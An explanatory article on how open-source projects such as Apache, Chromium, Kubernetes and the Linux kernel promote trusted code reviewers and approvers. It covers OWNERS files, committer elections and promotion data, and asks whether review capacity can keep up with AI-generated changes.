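# How open-source projects promote trusted code reviewers, and whether their number can keep pace with AI-written code

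## What a trusted reviewer does and why projects limit the role

Open-source software has a public licence that lets anyone read, copy and modify its source code. Much of the world's computing depends on it. The Linux kernel runs most servers and every Android phone, and Google builds its Chrome browser from Chromium, an open-source project. The Apache Software Foundation, a US charity that grew out of a web server project, hosts several hundred projects. The people who work on a project often have different employers or none, and many never meet. They share a repository, which stores the project's official code and the history of every edit to it.

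Anyone may propose a change to an open-source project's code, but far fewer people may decide that it goes in. Kernel developers call a proposed change a patch, Chromium developers call it a CL (for "change list"), and users of GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, call it a pull request. A trusted reviewer is a person whose approval the project accepts as grounds for merging a change, which means making it part of the official code. Projects generally promote trusted reviewers from among their own contributors.

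### From proposal to merge

Suppose a contributor wants to add a new option to a command in Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines. *OWNERS Files*, the project's guide to its review process, describes what happens next.

She edits her own copy of the code and opens a pull request, which shows the lines she would add and remove. Many of the project's directories contain a file named OWNERS that lists the people responsible for the code there. Before anyone reviews the pull request, a program finds the OWNERS files nearest to the code she changed, asks at least two people to review it, and suggests an approver from each file.

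A reviewer then reads the change for correctness, style and sound engineering. He might ask for a test, or notice that the option fails on an empty input. She revises the change and he reads it again, and they may repeat this several times. Once satisfied, he types the command /lgtm, short for "looks good to me". An approver then takes a wider view, checking how the option interacts with other features, whether older and newer versions of the system will still work together, and whether the project can accept the way she has defined the option. If the change falls under several OWNERS files, an approver from each has to type /approve. Software then checks that both labels are present and that the change isn't on hold, runs any automatic tests one last time, and merges it.

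So a person must judge a change twice, at the review and at the approval, even if it passes the tests. Projects do make limited exceptions. Under the rules in Chromium's *Code Reviews*, a bot can stand in for the human reviewer when a change is verifiably safe, such as a translation file or a clean revert (one that exactly undoes an earlier change). But Chromium's developers deliberately did not let the bot give an owner's approval, the sign-off that each affected directory requires. If the bot could approve changes this way, anyone able to create a revert could undo a security fix without a second person seeing it.

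### Commenting, approving and writing

"Reviewing" can mean commenting on a change, approving it or writing it to the repository. These are separate powers, and projects grant them very differently.

Commenting requires almost no trust. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, anyone with read access to a repository can review the changes that others propose there, which for a public project means almost anyone. A stranger can even select "Approve", but that approval is only advice. A project can require a set number of approvals before a merge, and under the settings described in GitHub's *About protected branches*, these must come from people with write permission or from the designated owners of the affected code.

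The Linux kernel makes this distinction less sharply. Reviewers record their approval with a "Reviewed-by:" tag, and Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* allows any interested person who has done the work to offer one. A tag from someone known to understand the subject and review thoroughly makes a patch more likely to be accepted, but the maintainer responsible for that part of the kernel decides.

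A committer is a person who holds the commit right, which is permission to write to the main repository. In some projects this right is close to a formality. In Kubernetes, a bot does the writing. Google reviews almost every change to its internal code, but lets authors commit their own work once the right colleagues have approved it. By contrast, only Linus Torvalds can merge changes into the Linux kernel's mainline, the official version, though most of the judging happens before anything reaches him. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* reports that for an older release, 2.6.38, he chose only 112 of the more than 9,500 patches himself. He took the rest in batches from maintainers, who had often taken them from other maintainers further down, each trusting the one below. Kernel developers call this the chain of trust.

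Apache projects separate these powers less. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *How it works*, a committer can write to the repository without depending on anyone else, but the Project Management Committee (PMC), which governs the project, can still reject the change.

The number of people with commit rights is therefore a poor measure of how much reviewing a project can do. The power to approve changes makes someone a trusted reviewer, and projects grant it differently. Apache committees elect committers, Chromium gives owners approval rights over specific directories, and the kernel relies on review tags and the maintainers listed in its MAINTAINERS file.

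### What an approval vouches for

A change can pass every test and still deserve rejection. In the Linux kernel, a reviewer who offers a Reviewed-by line declares that the patch is worthwhile and has no known issues that would count against including it. The reviewer also states that they do not guarantee the patch will do what its author intended.

That makes sense once one considers what happens after the merge. If a bug slips through, whoever runs into it can report it or fix it. A feature that nobody should have added is harder to remove, because users come to depend on it and someone, quite possibly not the author, has to keep it working each time the code around it changes. Kernel developers ask authors to keep taking responsibility for their code, but admit that it is perfectly possible to merge something and forget about it. They also want each patch to make a desirable change. For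 large and controversial patches the process can take years, and testing probably accounts for little of that time.

Google splits the judgement among three roles, though one person often fills all of them. A fellow engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that another person can understand it. An engineer with a qualification in the programming language confirms that the code follows the company's conventions. The owner of the directory asks whether the code will be hard to maintain, whether it adds to the team's technical debt (the future work that today's shortcuts create) and whether the team has the expertise to look after it. Reading the change is not enough to answer the owner's questions, because the answers depend on who is in the team, what else it has promised to support and where the software is heading.

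Some projects write this requirement down. *How to Gain Commit Rights in Modern Top Open Source Communities?* (Tan, Gong and colleagues, 2024) collects the policies by which 43 popular projects choose their committers. The qualifications in these policies include understanding the project's current state, its direction, and how a change will affect the rest of the system.

### Layers, and promotion from within

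Researchers picture an open-source project as an onion. Nakakoji and colleagues first proposed the model, with eight roles ranging from passive users to active developers, according to *Classifying Developers into Core and Peripheral* (2016). Crowston and Howison's simpler version, summarised in *CROSS* (2024), has four layers. Core developers at the centre write most of the code and oversee the design. Co-developers surround them and submit patches, which the core developers review and check in. The next layer is users who report bugs, and the outermost is people who only use the software.

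Apache's roles follow roughly the same pattern, with formal powers attached. Users send in bug reports and suggestions. Contributors supply code or documentation but, as the Apache Software Foundation defines them, have no specific role in governance. Committers can write to the repository, and PMC members can also vote on who joins them. (Researchers often identify the core by counting commits or lines of code. That measures output, which is a different thing from permission.)

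A promotion ladder is the ordered set of ranks from newcomer to trusted reviewer, with the conditions for moving up. Each rank typically keeps the powers of the one below. In Kubernetes' *Roles and responsibilities*, for instance, an approver for the project's documentation can do everything a reviewer can and can also publish contributors' work. *CROSS* cites research that found some occasional volunteers do not want to become regulars or move up. A project with many contributors may therefore have few candidates for promotion.

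Projects limit the role because they cannot let people assess themselves. Karl Fogel, a developer who wrote a handbook on running open-source projects, observes in Producing OSS's *Committers* that more people feel qualified to change a program than are qualified. Experience on another project is not enough either. A seasoned programmer who is new to a project usually needs help before changing it, and Apache projects elect their committers separately because merit in one does not necessarily carry over to another.

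Fogel argues against testing applicants because he thinks a committer needs good judgement more than technical skill or deep familiarity with the code. Judgement includes knowing what to leave alone. A person who has only ever fixed small problems can qualify if the fixes are clean and numerous enough to show a pattern. An exam could show that candidates can solve a hard problem on the day, but it would reveal little about whether they stay away from problems that are too hard for them or how they behave in an argument with colleagues. Fogel reports that debates over a proposed committer usually concern behaviour.

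Mistakes are also awkward to undo. Version control makes it easy to reverse bad code, so in Fogel's view the larger risk in a poor appointment is that the project may later have to take the right away, which is unpleasant and can split a community. (He has careless or quarrelsome committers in mind. A malicious one is a different problem.)

Promotion from within is also practical because existing reviewers have to read a contributor's changes anyway, so they gather evidence for promotion as they work. But they gather it only as fast as they read those changes, so overloaded reviewers will be slow to notice who could join them.

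None of this justifies keeping the number of trusted reviewers small. Producing OSS warns against letting committership become an exclusive club, and Fogel would rather have 100 committers, 88 of whom fix typos and small bugs a few times a year, than only the 12 who do the heavy work. The early Apache group saw newcomers as volunteers who wanted to help rather than rivals for a position. Hiring can fill a gap for one employer, but the Linux kernel documentation warns companies that recruiting well-known developers is expensive and does little to enlarge the pool of experienced ones, so someone still has to bring new people up to the standard.

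### Promotions against arrivals

Review capacity is the amount of change that a project's trusted reviewers can examine properly in a given period. It depends on how many reviewers there are, how much time each can give (most kernel maintainers have day jobs) and how well they know the code. Kubernetes treats the number of reviewers as the limit on a project's speed, and their knowledge of the code as the limit on the quality of its reviews. Reviewers from outside the project don't yet know the code, so they are of limited use at first. Chromium tells owners with an unsustainable load to work on promoting more people to owner, and forbids them to discourage people from sending reviews.

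Promoting more reviewers may not be enough to keep up with the number of changes. Suppose a hypothetical project has 20 trusted reviewers who can each examine ten changes a week, and 200 changes arrive weekly. Over a year the project promotes five people and loses two, so its weekly capacity rises from 200 to 230 if everyone works at the same pace. The project can then handle a 10% increase in arrivals, to 220, but if arrivals double to 400, 170 changes a week will wait, get a hurried look or go unread.

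AI tools increase the number of submitted changes but not the number of reviewers. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) points out that making code easier to generate does not necessarily make it easier to review, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also raises the concern that contributors' gains can mean more work for reviewers. The question is whether projects can promote trusted reviewers, after allowing for those who leave, as fast as the flow of changes grows. The same question arises wherever AI produces work faster than people can learn to check it. Review capacity can also grow if each reviewer handles more changes without reading them less carefully, or if software can take over some of the judgement that projects now reserve for people.

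## Apache committers: election by vote

Apache projects elect their trusted reviewers. The members of a project's Project Management Committee (PMC) vote, usually after watching the candidate work for months. Candidates don't apply or take an exam, so a PMC member has to notice them first.

### Ranks and powers

The main ranks in the Apache Software Foundation's *The ASF contributor ladder* above that of an ordinary user are these:

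| Rank | Who grants it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Nobody; anyone can start | Proposing changes, reporting bugs, answering questions, advisory votes |
| Committer | The project's PMC | Writing to the repository, including other people's changes |
| PMC member | The PMC, after notice to the foundation's board | Binding votes on releases, new committers and new PMC members |
| Foundation member | The foundation's existing members | A vote for the board of directors |

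How much a committer may do alone depends on the project. Some projects use commit-then-review, in which committers put changes straight into the repository and colleagues look at them afterwards. Others use review-then-commit, in which another committer has to approve a change before it goes in. A project can also mix the two, for instance by letting committers edit documentation freely while requiring approval for code.

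Whether a project reviews changes before or after they are committed affects how much a promotion adds to its review capacity. Suppose a contributor sends in five good changes a week, each of which a committer has to read and apply. In a commit-then-review project, electing her takes those five changes out of the queue immediately, even if she never reviews anyone else's work, though her colleagues are still supposed to check them afterward. In a review-then-commit project, her changes stay in the queue, and capacity grows only if she starts reviewing what others send.

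Each project management committee (PMC) sets its own standard for promotion, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *PMCs*. A committer from another Apache project has to build up merit again, but not entirely from scratch, because the PMC's members often know them by reputation.

### From nomination to commit right

The process starts with contributions that the PMC can see. The Apache Software Foundation's *Becoming a committer* advises aspiring committers to read the developer mailing list, preferably every day, work on small and large problems, and answer users' questions. They can also test a new version before its release and report their findings in the release vote, where their vote is only advisory.

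Next, a PMC member proposes the candidate on the project's private mailing list. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Adding committers*, any member may do this, and none should assume that the chair will. The list is private so that members can discuss the candidate frankly, but they have some reason for restraint because a candidate who later joins the PMC can read the archive.

If most responses are favourable, a member opens a week-long vote. PMC members vote +1 for yes and −1 for no. The candidate needs at least three +1 votes and no vetoes, so one determined opponent can defeat a nomination that ten colleagues support. An older version of the Apache Software Foundation's election guide required the objector to give reasons and be prepared to defend them, and allowed the other members to try to change their mind.

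That is stricter than the rule for publishing software. Under the Apache Software Foundation's general voting rules, a release needs three +1 votes and more votes for than against, and nobody can veto it. Vetoes apply to votes on code changes, and the objector must give a technical justification. The general rules have no separate category for electing people, and PMCs tend to treat a candidate like a contested code change. The Apache Software Foundation's *Decision Making*, which sets the rules for the Apache Training project, is typical in requiring a majority for releases and consensus for new committers. A PMC may adopt a different procedure if it documents it.

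Elections are hard for a PMC that is short of active members. A PMC needs at least three, and if it has exactly three, all of them must vote in favor. The Apache Software Foundation's *Project Management Committee Guide* allows the remaining members to ask the foundation's board to appoint a new PMC member if too few people vote.

The PMC invites a successful candidate privately, and the candidate can decline privately too. The foundation considers someone a committer once they have accepted the PMC's invitation, and repository access follows from that. The model letter in the older guide offers the privileges on the understanding that the recipient will use common sense: "We like to work on trust rather than unnecessary constraints." It also says the role does not require them to participate more than they already do.

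Promotion gives committers the power to review but no firm duty to do so. The Apache Software Foundation's *Committers' FAQs* lists discussing, reviewing and applying other people's patches among a committer's responsibilities, but it also says volunteers have the right to set their own priorities.

Anyone who accepts and has no agreement on file then signs an Individual Contributor License Agreement, which covers the rights to their contributions, and sends it to the foundation's secretary. Once the secretary has filed it, the foundation's infrastructure team creates an account, the PMC chair ensures it has access to the right repository, and the PMC publicly announces the new committer. Someone who is already a committer on another Apache project needs only the access. Filing can take a week or two and creating the account a few more days, so the process takes about a month at most, including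 the week of voting. If a newcomer waits a year for commit rights, nearly all of that year passes before anyone calls a vote.

### Joining the PMC, and going quiet

Committers cannot approve a release or elect anyone until they are promoted again, to the PMC. The Apache Software Foundation advises PMCs to look for candidates with a wider view of the project than a committer needs. Good candidates take an interest in areas outside their own work, help newcomers, know how to check a release, and are willing to review changes they did not write. The vote again requires three +1s and no vetoes. It runs for at least 72 hours, although the foundation's *Inviting a New PMC member* recommends a week. The foundation's board then has 72 hours to object, which it rarely does.

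Some PMCs elect new committers straight into the PMC, while others wait months or years between the two stages. Combining the stages can help a project that needs more reviewers, since each new committer can immediately nominate and vote for the next, but it also gives each of them a veto.

Apache treats merit as permanent, so committer status never expires. The foundation may deactivate an account for security reasons after a long absence, usually six months or more, but most projects restore it on request. Apache NiFi (2025) adopted a more exact rule for committers who are not on its PMC. They lose access after a year without public activity and can regain it by email during the following year. After two years, they need a new nomination and vote. A single comment on a bug report or message to a mailing list counts as activity, so a committer can stay on NiFi's roster for years without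 reviewing any code.

Removing someone who is active but does the job badly is harder. Apache Training requires the same consensus to remove a committer as to elect one, so a single PMC member can block the removal. Only the foundation's board can remove a PMC member who does not want to leave.

### How high the bar is

The foundation deliberately leaves its criteria open. It warns contributors that they can follow all of its advice for years and still not become committers, because the members of a PMC decide for their own reasons. It describes promotion as an investment by the project rather than a reward.

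PMC members are supposed to consider how a candidate works with others, responds to criticism, guides newcomers and copes with dull tasks. To judge skill, the foundation suggests looking for a solid general understanding of the project, good contributions to discussion, and patches that a committer can apply after only a cursory review.

One argument against setting a numerical target is that it would attract people who want to hit the number. The foundation tells candidates that ticking boxes to game the system will reflect badly on them and probably on their employers. But it concedes that people like to know their "career path" and do not want to depend on "the whim of a secret committee", and it encourages projects with specific requirements to publish them.

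A few have done so. One is ManifoldCF, which connects document stores to search engines. While it was still in the Apache Software Foundation's incubator for new projects, its developers set a rough bar of three or four decent patches, with tests and documentation, in the foundation's wiki page *How To Become A Committer*. The page advised people to join early, because the bar is lower then. It also said that helping others respectfully on the mailing lists is often more important than writing amazing code.

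Apache Airflow's *Committers and PMC members* is far more detailed. (Airflow schedules and runs data-processing jobs.) Its prerequisites include contributing consistently for at least three months, being visible in the project's discussions, and helping other contributors, partly by reviewing their code. A candidate should also show several items from a longer list, such as good commits, testing of releases, or knowledge of particular parts of the software. A person can become a committer without changing any code, though this is rare. To join the PMC, a committer must have served for at least three months and voted consistently on at least the last three releases. If the PMC wants more evidence, it can appoint a mentor other than the person who proposed the candidate.

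Until a revision proposed in January 2026, Airflow's general prerequisites asked for contribution over the "last few months" and did not mention reviewing. The revision added the three-month minimum and a line about reviewing other people's code. A developer with the username amoghrajesh suggested the guidelines' current wording about constructive feedback.

The foundation worries more about setting the bar for committers too high than too low. It argues that promoting someone too early carries very little risk because errors in code can be reversed, while a contributor who waits too long may get frustrated and leave for good. It says that overly high bars have eventually killed many projects, but it doesn't name any. Fogel's concern about having to revoke commit rights still applies, particularly where removal requires consensus.

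### A newcomer to Apache Pluto

In August 2006 a university student wrote to the mailing list of Apache Pluto, software for assembling web portals from small components. *Developer initiation and social interactions in OSS* (Gharehyazie, Posnett and colleagues, 2015) calls him John and reconstructs what happened to him from the list's archive. He and other students were building a prototype for a new version of the standard that Pluto implements, and he hoped to develop the code with the project.

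The project welcomed John but did not give him commit rights. A member of the mailing list suggested creating a branch, a parallel line of the code, for the students' work. John would attach patches to entries in the issue tracker, and the existing committers would add them to the repository. The member added that John might earn committer status in time.

By March 2007 John had submitted 33 patches, nearly five a month, and each needed a committer's help to go in. He suggested that everybody might benefit if he committed the patches himself, and asked for comments on anything the students had got wrong. The reply, in effect, told him to wait. It acknowledged his frustration, encouraged him to keep discussing design decisions on the list, and recommended that his group communicate exclusively there, since becoming a committer was "as much (if not more) about community involvement as it is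 about code". He carried on and became a committer in August 2007, a year after his first message.

The advice was about where the students talked, not the quality of their patches. It mattered because a PMC can't judge how people argue or take criticism if they settle everything among themselves. But the delay meant that committers had to spend five more months handling patches for someone they would soon trust to do it alone.

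### Messages, patches and promotion

The same study tests whether John's advisers were right about what counts. Gharehyazie and colleagues collected mailing-list archives, patches and repository histories from six Apache projects, covering periods between 2000 and March 2012. They used the mailing lists to build a network of who replied to whom. To measure two-way communication, they gave each person a message count, which was the number of replies the person sent plus the number they received, so an unanswered message added nothing. They counted patches whether or not the project accepted them, and took a person's first commit to the repository as the date of promotion.

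For each project they then tried to predict, from a person's first three months, whether that person would ever become a committer. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of promotion from an equation of this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ ln(project age + 0.5) + b₂ ln(patches + 0.5) + b₃ ln(messages + 0.5)

Project age is the age of the mailing list, in days, when the person joined. The researchers added 0.5 to each count before taking logarithms, which makes a count of zero usable. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of promotion. In Ant, a tool for building software, b₃ was 1.07 and b₂ was 0.61. Other things being equal, a newcomer with twice as many messages had about 2.1 times the odds of promotion, and one with twice as many patches had about 1.5 times the odds.

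The researchers also compared simpler models, one based on patches and one based on messages. They fitted each model to two thirds of the people in a project, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this 250 times with different splits. The scores below give the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen future committer above a randomly chosen person who never became one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

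| Project | People in the mailing-list network | Promoted people studied | Score from patches | Score from messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,416 | 31 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Axis2/C | 600 | 21 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Log4j | 539 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Lucene | 2,155 | 32 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Pluto | 266 | 14 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Solr | 840 | 14 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Messages predicted promotion clearly better than patches in Ant, Log4j and Solr. The two predicted it about equally well in the other three projects, including Pluto, where John heard that community involvement might matter more than code. The researchers conclude that communication is the better predictor overall and that a model can do without patches, but in those three projects a model could do about as well with either one alone.

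The three-month window also put patches at a disadvantage. Only 45 of the 122 promoted people had submitted any patch by then, and in Log4j only one of the ten had. A patch count can't distinguish people when nearly all of them have zero, which probably explains Log4j's strange score of 0.30. Patches submitted in later months may have mattered more to the voters.

The samples are also small. A third of Log4j's promoted people is about three, so one unusual career can shift a score based on them. The researchers left out 48 of the six projects' 170 committers because they never appeared in the mailing-list network or had less than three months of activity there before their first commit. This excludes founders, but also anyone a project promoted quickly, so the study can't show what fast promotions depend on. It also establishes only a correlation. People may write a lot because an employer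 pays them to work on the project, or because they have already decided to stay.

Predictions from one month of messages were within 10% of the accuracy of those from three months, and the scores levelled off after three or four months. The median wait for promotion was four months in Log4j and between eight months and almost a year in five other projects. Even so, the predictions would be a poor basis for granting commit rights sooner, because only about 2% of the people in these networks ever became committers, and when the target is that rare, even a good model raises many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people join a project and 20 of them will eventually become committers. A model that identifies 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 20% of the rest would list 16 future committers and 196 other people. Such a list would still help a PMC decide whom to mentor.

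Activity also tended to rise as promotion approached. Among 67 people with at least six months of messages both before and after their first commit, the researchers found a statistically significant increase beforehand in three of the six projects. Activity trended downwards afterwards in five projects, but the fall was not significant in any of them. One group showed little change, and many of its members were already well known at Apache or were committers on other projects there. The researchers suggest that such people need to do much less to build a reputation. Some trust therefore seems to carry over between projects, even though the rules don't let merit transfer.

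Finally, promotion became less likely as projects aged. When the researchers split each project's participants into earlier and later joiners, the later ones had lower odds of promotion in all six projects, after allowing for patches and messages, and the difference was statistically significant in three. A later joiner's odds were about 30% lower than an earlier joiner's in Ant and about 92% lower in Lucene, a search library. Some of this difference could arise because people who joined a few months before the records end had little time to be elected. Still, the pattern fits ManifoldCF's advice to join early, and it is a problem for mature projects, which need new reviewers as much as young ones do.

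### What the vote can and cannot test

The election is a good way to judge conduct. The voters have seen the candidate disagree with people, take criticism and deal with beginners, often over many months, and they can discuss it candidly. Because a single veto blocks a candidate, someone whom one PMC member finds impossible to work with is unlikely to be elected. A PMC can also judge persistence, and John's extra five months were good evidence of it. But contributions only show persistence if they take some effort. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, writes that he used to treat the work behind a pull request to Apache DataFusion as evidence of commitment, until a flood of AI-generated pull requests made that impossible.

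Skill at reviewing gets much less attention. The foundation's suggestions for assessing ability are mostly about the candidate's own work, but a contributor whose patches need only a cursory look may still be bad at finding flaws in someone else's. The skills of writing and reviewing code surely overlap, but a reviewer also has to work out what a stranger was trying to do and which cases they missed. Mailing-list messages reveal little about that ability. Gharehyazie and colleagues did not analyse the messages' content, so their results cannot show whether PMCs were rewarding helpful criticism or simply taking part.

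Reviewing seems to help a candidate in practice. Tan and colleagues found that developers who actively review code are more likely to gain commit rights, and Airflow now asks for it explicitly. But someone can review often without catching real problems, and neither the foundation's criteria nor Airflow's include a check for this. A PMC could check roughly by reading the candidate's public comments on other people's changes and seeing which ones led to fixes.

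## Chromium owners: approval rights by directory

Chromium committers can review changes anywhere in the main code. Owners are committers whom the project lists in OWNERS files as qualified to judge a particular directory. Every change needs approval from an owner of each directory it touches, unless its author is an owner there. Apache committers, by contrast, usually have rights across a whole project.

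### Becoming a committer

Chromium's *Become a Committer* currently requires three existing committers to vouch for a candidate, and at least one of them must be an owner somewhere in the main repository. Candidates can start the process by asking someone who has reviewed their changes to nominate them. That person emails the other committers to explain why the candidate should join, and two more committers second the nomination. The process usually takes no more than two weeks.

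The three committers vouch for the candidate's intentions and security credentials, but not for their programming. Someone whose employer already contributes to Chromium may vouch for any coworker who works on it as part of their job. Other candidates need a personal relationship with the people vouching for them, which often means having met at a conference or on several video calls. Sponsors are therefore easier to find for an engineer who joins Microsoft's browser team, and can probably ask three coworkers, than for a student working alone at home. Chromium also bars employees of companies on US restricted-party lists.

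An older version of Chromium's rules asked committer candidates for 10 to 20 non-trivial patches, reviewed by at least three different people, and gave committers five working days to object. In April 2026, *Committer Requirements regarding AI code* (Ravichandran, 2026) announced that candidates could use AI tools, but that their qualifying patches had to demonstrate their own ability to produce high-quality code. By September, Chromium had dropped the patch requirement. It gives no reason on the committer page, so the two changes may be unrelated, though a patch count is weaker evidence of skill when software can write the patches.

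The first rank, committer, is now evidence of little more than good faith, but a new committer's approval counts immediately. Chromium relies on committers to approve only changes they are qualified to review, and it may revoke the status of those who don't. Chromium tests competence mainly at the second rank.

### Becoming an owner

Chromium requires a prospective owner to have been a committer for at least three months. The candidate should also have made many non-trivial changes to the directory, and have written or reviewed substantial work there in the last ninety days. Chromium may relax both expectations for directories that seldom change. Good judgement, teamwork and enough time to review promptly matter too.

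Finally, the candidate should already be acting as an owner, giving high-quality reviews and design feedback. Candidates can do this because any committer may review a change before an owner approves it. They can practise on real code, and the existing owners can see which problems they catch. Apache's general criteria for committers require much less evidence of this kind.

To add an owner, someone uploads a change that adds the candidate to the OWNERS file and copies in the other owners. The existing owners decide by consensus and can raise concerns even after the change is merged. If they disagree, they take the matter to the owners of the directory above or to the senior engineers listed in a top-level file, ATL_OWNERS. A few areas, including parts of Blink, the engine that renders web pages, have a more formal nomination process.

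The minimum tenure used to be six months. *Restriction to become OWNER in Chromium project* (Honda, 2018) objected that no amount of effort could shorten the wait, so the rule did not reflect a person's ability. Honda also saw a general shortage of owners. One developer replied that he was already in two OWNERS files after less than five months on Chrome. He explained that no software enforced the rule and the existing owners had approved him. The participants settled on recommending three months, which Chromium has since made a requirement. Yuri Wiitala suggested requiring several years for the most important directories, but Peter Kasting preferred to trust the owners there to choose sensibly.

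### Shadow reviews

One part of Chromium goes further and trains its candidates. The web applications directory contains code for websites that users install like ordinary programs, and mistakes there can be expensive. According to Chromium's *Expectations for chrome/browser/web_applications/OWNERS*, a candidate who meets the general requirements asks an owner for "shadowed reviews". (Here recent work can date from the last six months instead of ninety days.)

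Over the next week or so, the owner sends the candidate a few changes to review. The candidate reviews each one first, and the owner then gives feedback on what the candidate wrote or missed, in the review itself, privately or in person. The guidelines recommend meeting in person because discussion is faster. It usually takes more than one such review to satisfy the owner, who then proposes adding the candidate to the OWNERS file and explains why.

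The directory's guidelines include sample comments that show what owners should look for. In one, the reviewer objects to adding a database because the code already has too many sources of truth, and moving data out of a badly chosen database later would be difficult and risky. In another, the reviewer points out that a test could alter the operating system of the machine running it. In a third, the reviewer asks the author to lock data that another operation might modify at the same time. An automated test could easily miss the first problem, since the new database might work perfectly.

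Of the promotion procedures in Apache's and Chromium's documentation described so far, only this one teaches reviewing itself. It takes little extra work, because the changes need reviewing anyway and the owner only has to spend additional time on feedback. The guidelines include no evidence that people trained this way catch more mistakes, but watching a candidate review several changes tests reviewing skill more directly than reading code they wrote.

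### What goes in an OWNERS file

An OWNERS file is a short text file that software can read. Suppose a browser has a directory for playing media, with a subdirectory for captions, and these two files:

```
# media/OWNERS
ana@example.org
ben@example.org
per-file README.md=*

# media/captions/OWNERS
chloe@example.org
per-file *_messages*.h=set noparent
per-file *_messages*.h=file://ipc/SECURITY_OWNERS
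```

An owner of a directory can also approve changes in its subdirectories. For example, if Ana and Ben own media and Chloe owns media/captions, Ana and Ben can approve changes in both directories, while Chloe can approve them only in media/captions. Chromium advises authors to choose the available owner whose directory is closest to the changed code, since owners of higher-level directories may know that code less well.

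A line starting with "per-file" applies only to files whose names match a pattern. The asterisk after the equals sign makes every committer an owner, so any of them can approve an edit to the media directory's README. Chromium applies the same rule in its real top-level directory to its README, its list of authors and DEPS, which records the outside code the browser depends on.

Gerrit's *find-owners Backend* explains that the phrase "set noparent" stops ownership from passing down. (Gerrit is the software Chromium's developers use to review changes.) In the example, "set noparent" applies to files that define messages between the browser's separate processes. Only security reviewers from the list named on the next line can approve changes to those files, so Chloe cannot, though she owns everything else in the directory. Chromium wants developers to use the phrase rarely, only for approved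 purposes, and always with a reference to a list of people who can approve changes instead.

### Counting the approvals

Now suppose Esra, who is not a committer, fixes a bug by changing one file in media/captions and another in ui/menus, which Femi owns. She needs an owner's approval for each directory. Chromium also requires two committers to approve any change by a non-committer. Owners are committers, so approvals from Chloe and Femi would satisfy both rules.

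If Ana also owned ui/menus, she could give the owner's approval for both directories, but Esra would still need a second committer. If Esra's change also edited one of the message files, she would need a security reviewer too. That would make three people, unless the security reviewer also owned one of the directories.

For the simple version of the change, with no message file, the minimum number of people other than the author is as follows:

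| Author | One person owns both directories | Each directory has a different owner |
|---|---|---|
| Not a committer | 2 | 2 |
| Committer who owns neither directory | 1 | 2 |
| Committer who owns one or both | 1 | 1 |

Chromium's policy on AI-assisted coding explains that two committers must vouch for every change, and that a committer who writes one counts as the first. Authors therefore have to read and understand what they send, however they produced it, and committers who don't can lose their status. A newcomer is not yet a committer, so a newcomer's change needs two committers to vouch for it.

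This means newcomers' changes take the most work to review. The difference is clearest for changes to a single directory, which need approval from one other person if a committer wrote them and from two if an outsider did. If a directory receives 60 such changes a month, ten of them from outsiders, the committers' 50 changes need 50 approvals and the outsiders' ten need 20. Outsiders then account for a sixth of the changes but more than a quarter of the approvals. The second approval may take only a few minutes, but newcomers probably also need more explanation and more rounds of revision.

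Promoting those ten authors to committer would cut the total from 70 approvals to 60, even before they reviewed anyone else's code. Chromium's new nomination rules should make promotion easier for people with colleagues in the project, while contributors without such contacts will tend to need the second approval for longer.

### Mandatory review and its exceptions

Until March 2021, committers could get around these rules by approving their own changes or by using TBR ("to be reviewed") to skip the owner's approval. The ownership check ran in a script that developers could bypass. According to Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS*, outside contributors rarely did any of this, but it was more common inside Google.

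On 24 March 2021 Chromium moved the enforcement into Gerrit, which now blocks changes that lack the necessary approvals, though a few people can still push code directly in an emergency. Even documentation needs review. Developers argued about that at length, and most of the project's senior leaders concluded that better documentation was worth the lost time.

Without some exceptions, the new rules would have seriously hindered routine work. Rubber Stamper, the bot that approves verifiably safe changes, takes about a minute to check one. It accepts translations, exact reversals, and recent changes copied cleanly to release branches, the separate lines of code from which Google prepares new versions of Chrome. Its approval can replace the second committer's but never an owner's.

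The other main exception, a label called Owners-Override, does the reverse. It skips the owners' approval but leaves the requirement for code review in place. Chromium limits who can apply it and for what:

- Release managers and gardeners, the engineers on duty to keep the automatic builds and tests working, may use it for that work.
- Owners of widely used basic code may use it for mechanical edits that follow from a change to that code, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears.
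- Reviewers of large-scale changes may use it for an approved project that involves dozens of similar changes.
- The senior engineers in ATL_OWNERS may use it for anything the other groups can't handle.

Whoever applies the label must confirm that someone has properly reviewed every line. If a change renames a function that 40 directories call, one person who understands the renaming can judge all the edits better than 40 owners who each see one. These exceptions save many approvals, but only where the edits need little or no local knowledge.

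A gardener can also combine the two exceptions to reverse a change without waiting for another person, which saves time when a bad change has broken the build for everyone. This means a gardener can undo a security fix alone, which Chromium did not allow the bot to do. Only Google employees can be gardeners, partly because the job can require tools that Google does not make public.

### Slow replies and absent owners

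Chromium expects reviewers to give authors useful feedback three times each working day, or twice if they are in distant time zones. It previously asked only for a useful response within 24 hours, not counting weekends and holidays. If a reviewer doesn't respond within two working days, the author should add another reviewer without removing the first.

Chromium instructs owners who can't keep up to recruit more owners. But recruiting works better before the queue becomes unmanageable, because it adds to their work. They have to find a candidate, watch how the candidate reviews and perhaps give feedback on several shadow reviews. If the most promising person isn't yet a committer, the three-month minimum delays help further.

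Owners also have to triage and fix security bugs in their area, and Chromium tells those who cannot do so to remove their names from the OWNERS file. Each new owner therefore adds less review capacity than if reviewing were the whole job.

Some listed owners no longer review code. In *When people leave the project, please remove them from OWNERS* (2018), a developer who took turns handling security reports complained that outdated lists wasted everyone's time and sometimes left bugs with nobody working on them. The Chromium change *Remove non-committers from //gpu/GRAPHICS_TEAM_OWNERS* deleted 17 people from a single list because they were no longer committers. Some had left the project, and others had been inactive for more than a year.

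Hara (2021), in *[Action required] Removing inactive OWNERS*, tried to remove inactive owners across the whole codebase. Its 4,056 OWNERS files contained 6,958 names, and Hara flagged 462 of them, about 7%. These were people who had neither committed nor reviewed anything in the directory for six months while at least 20 changes touched it. Flagged owners could ask to stay.

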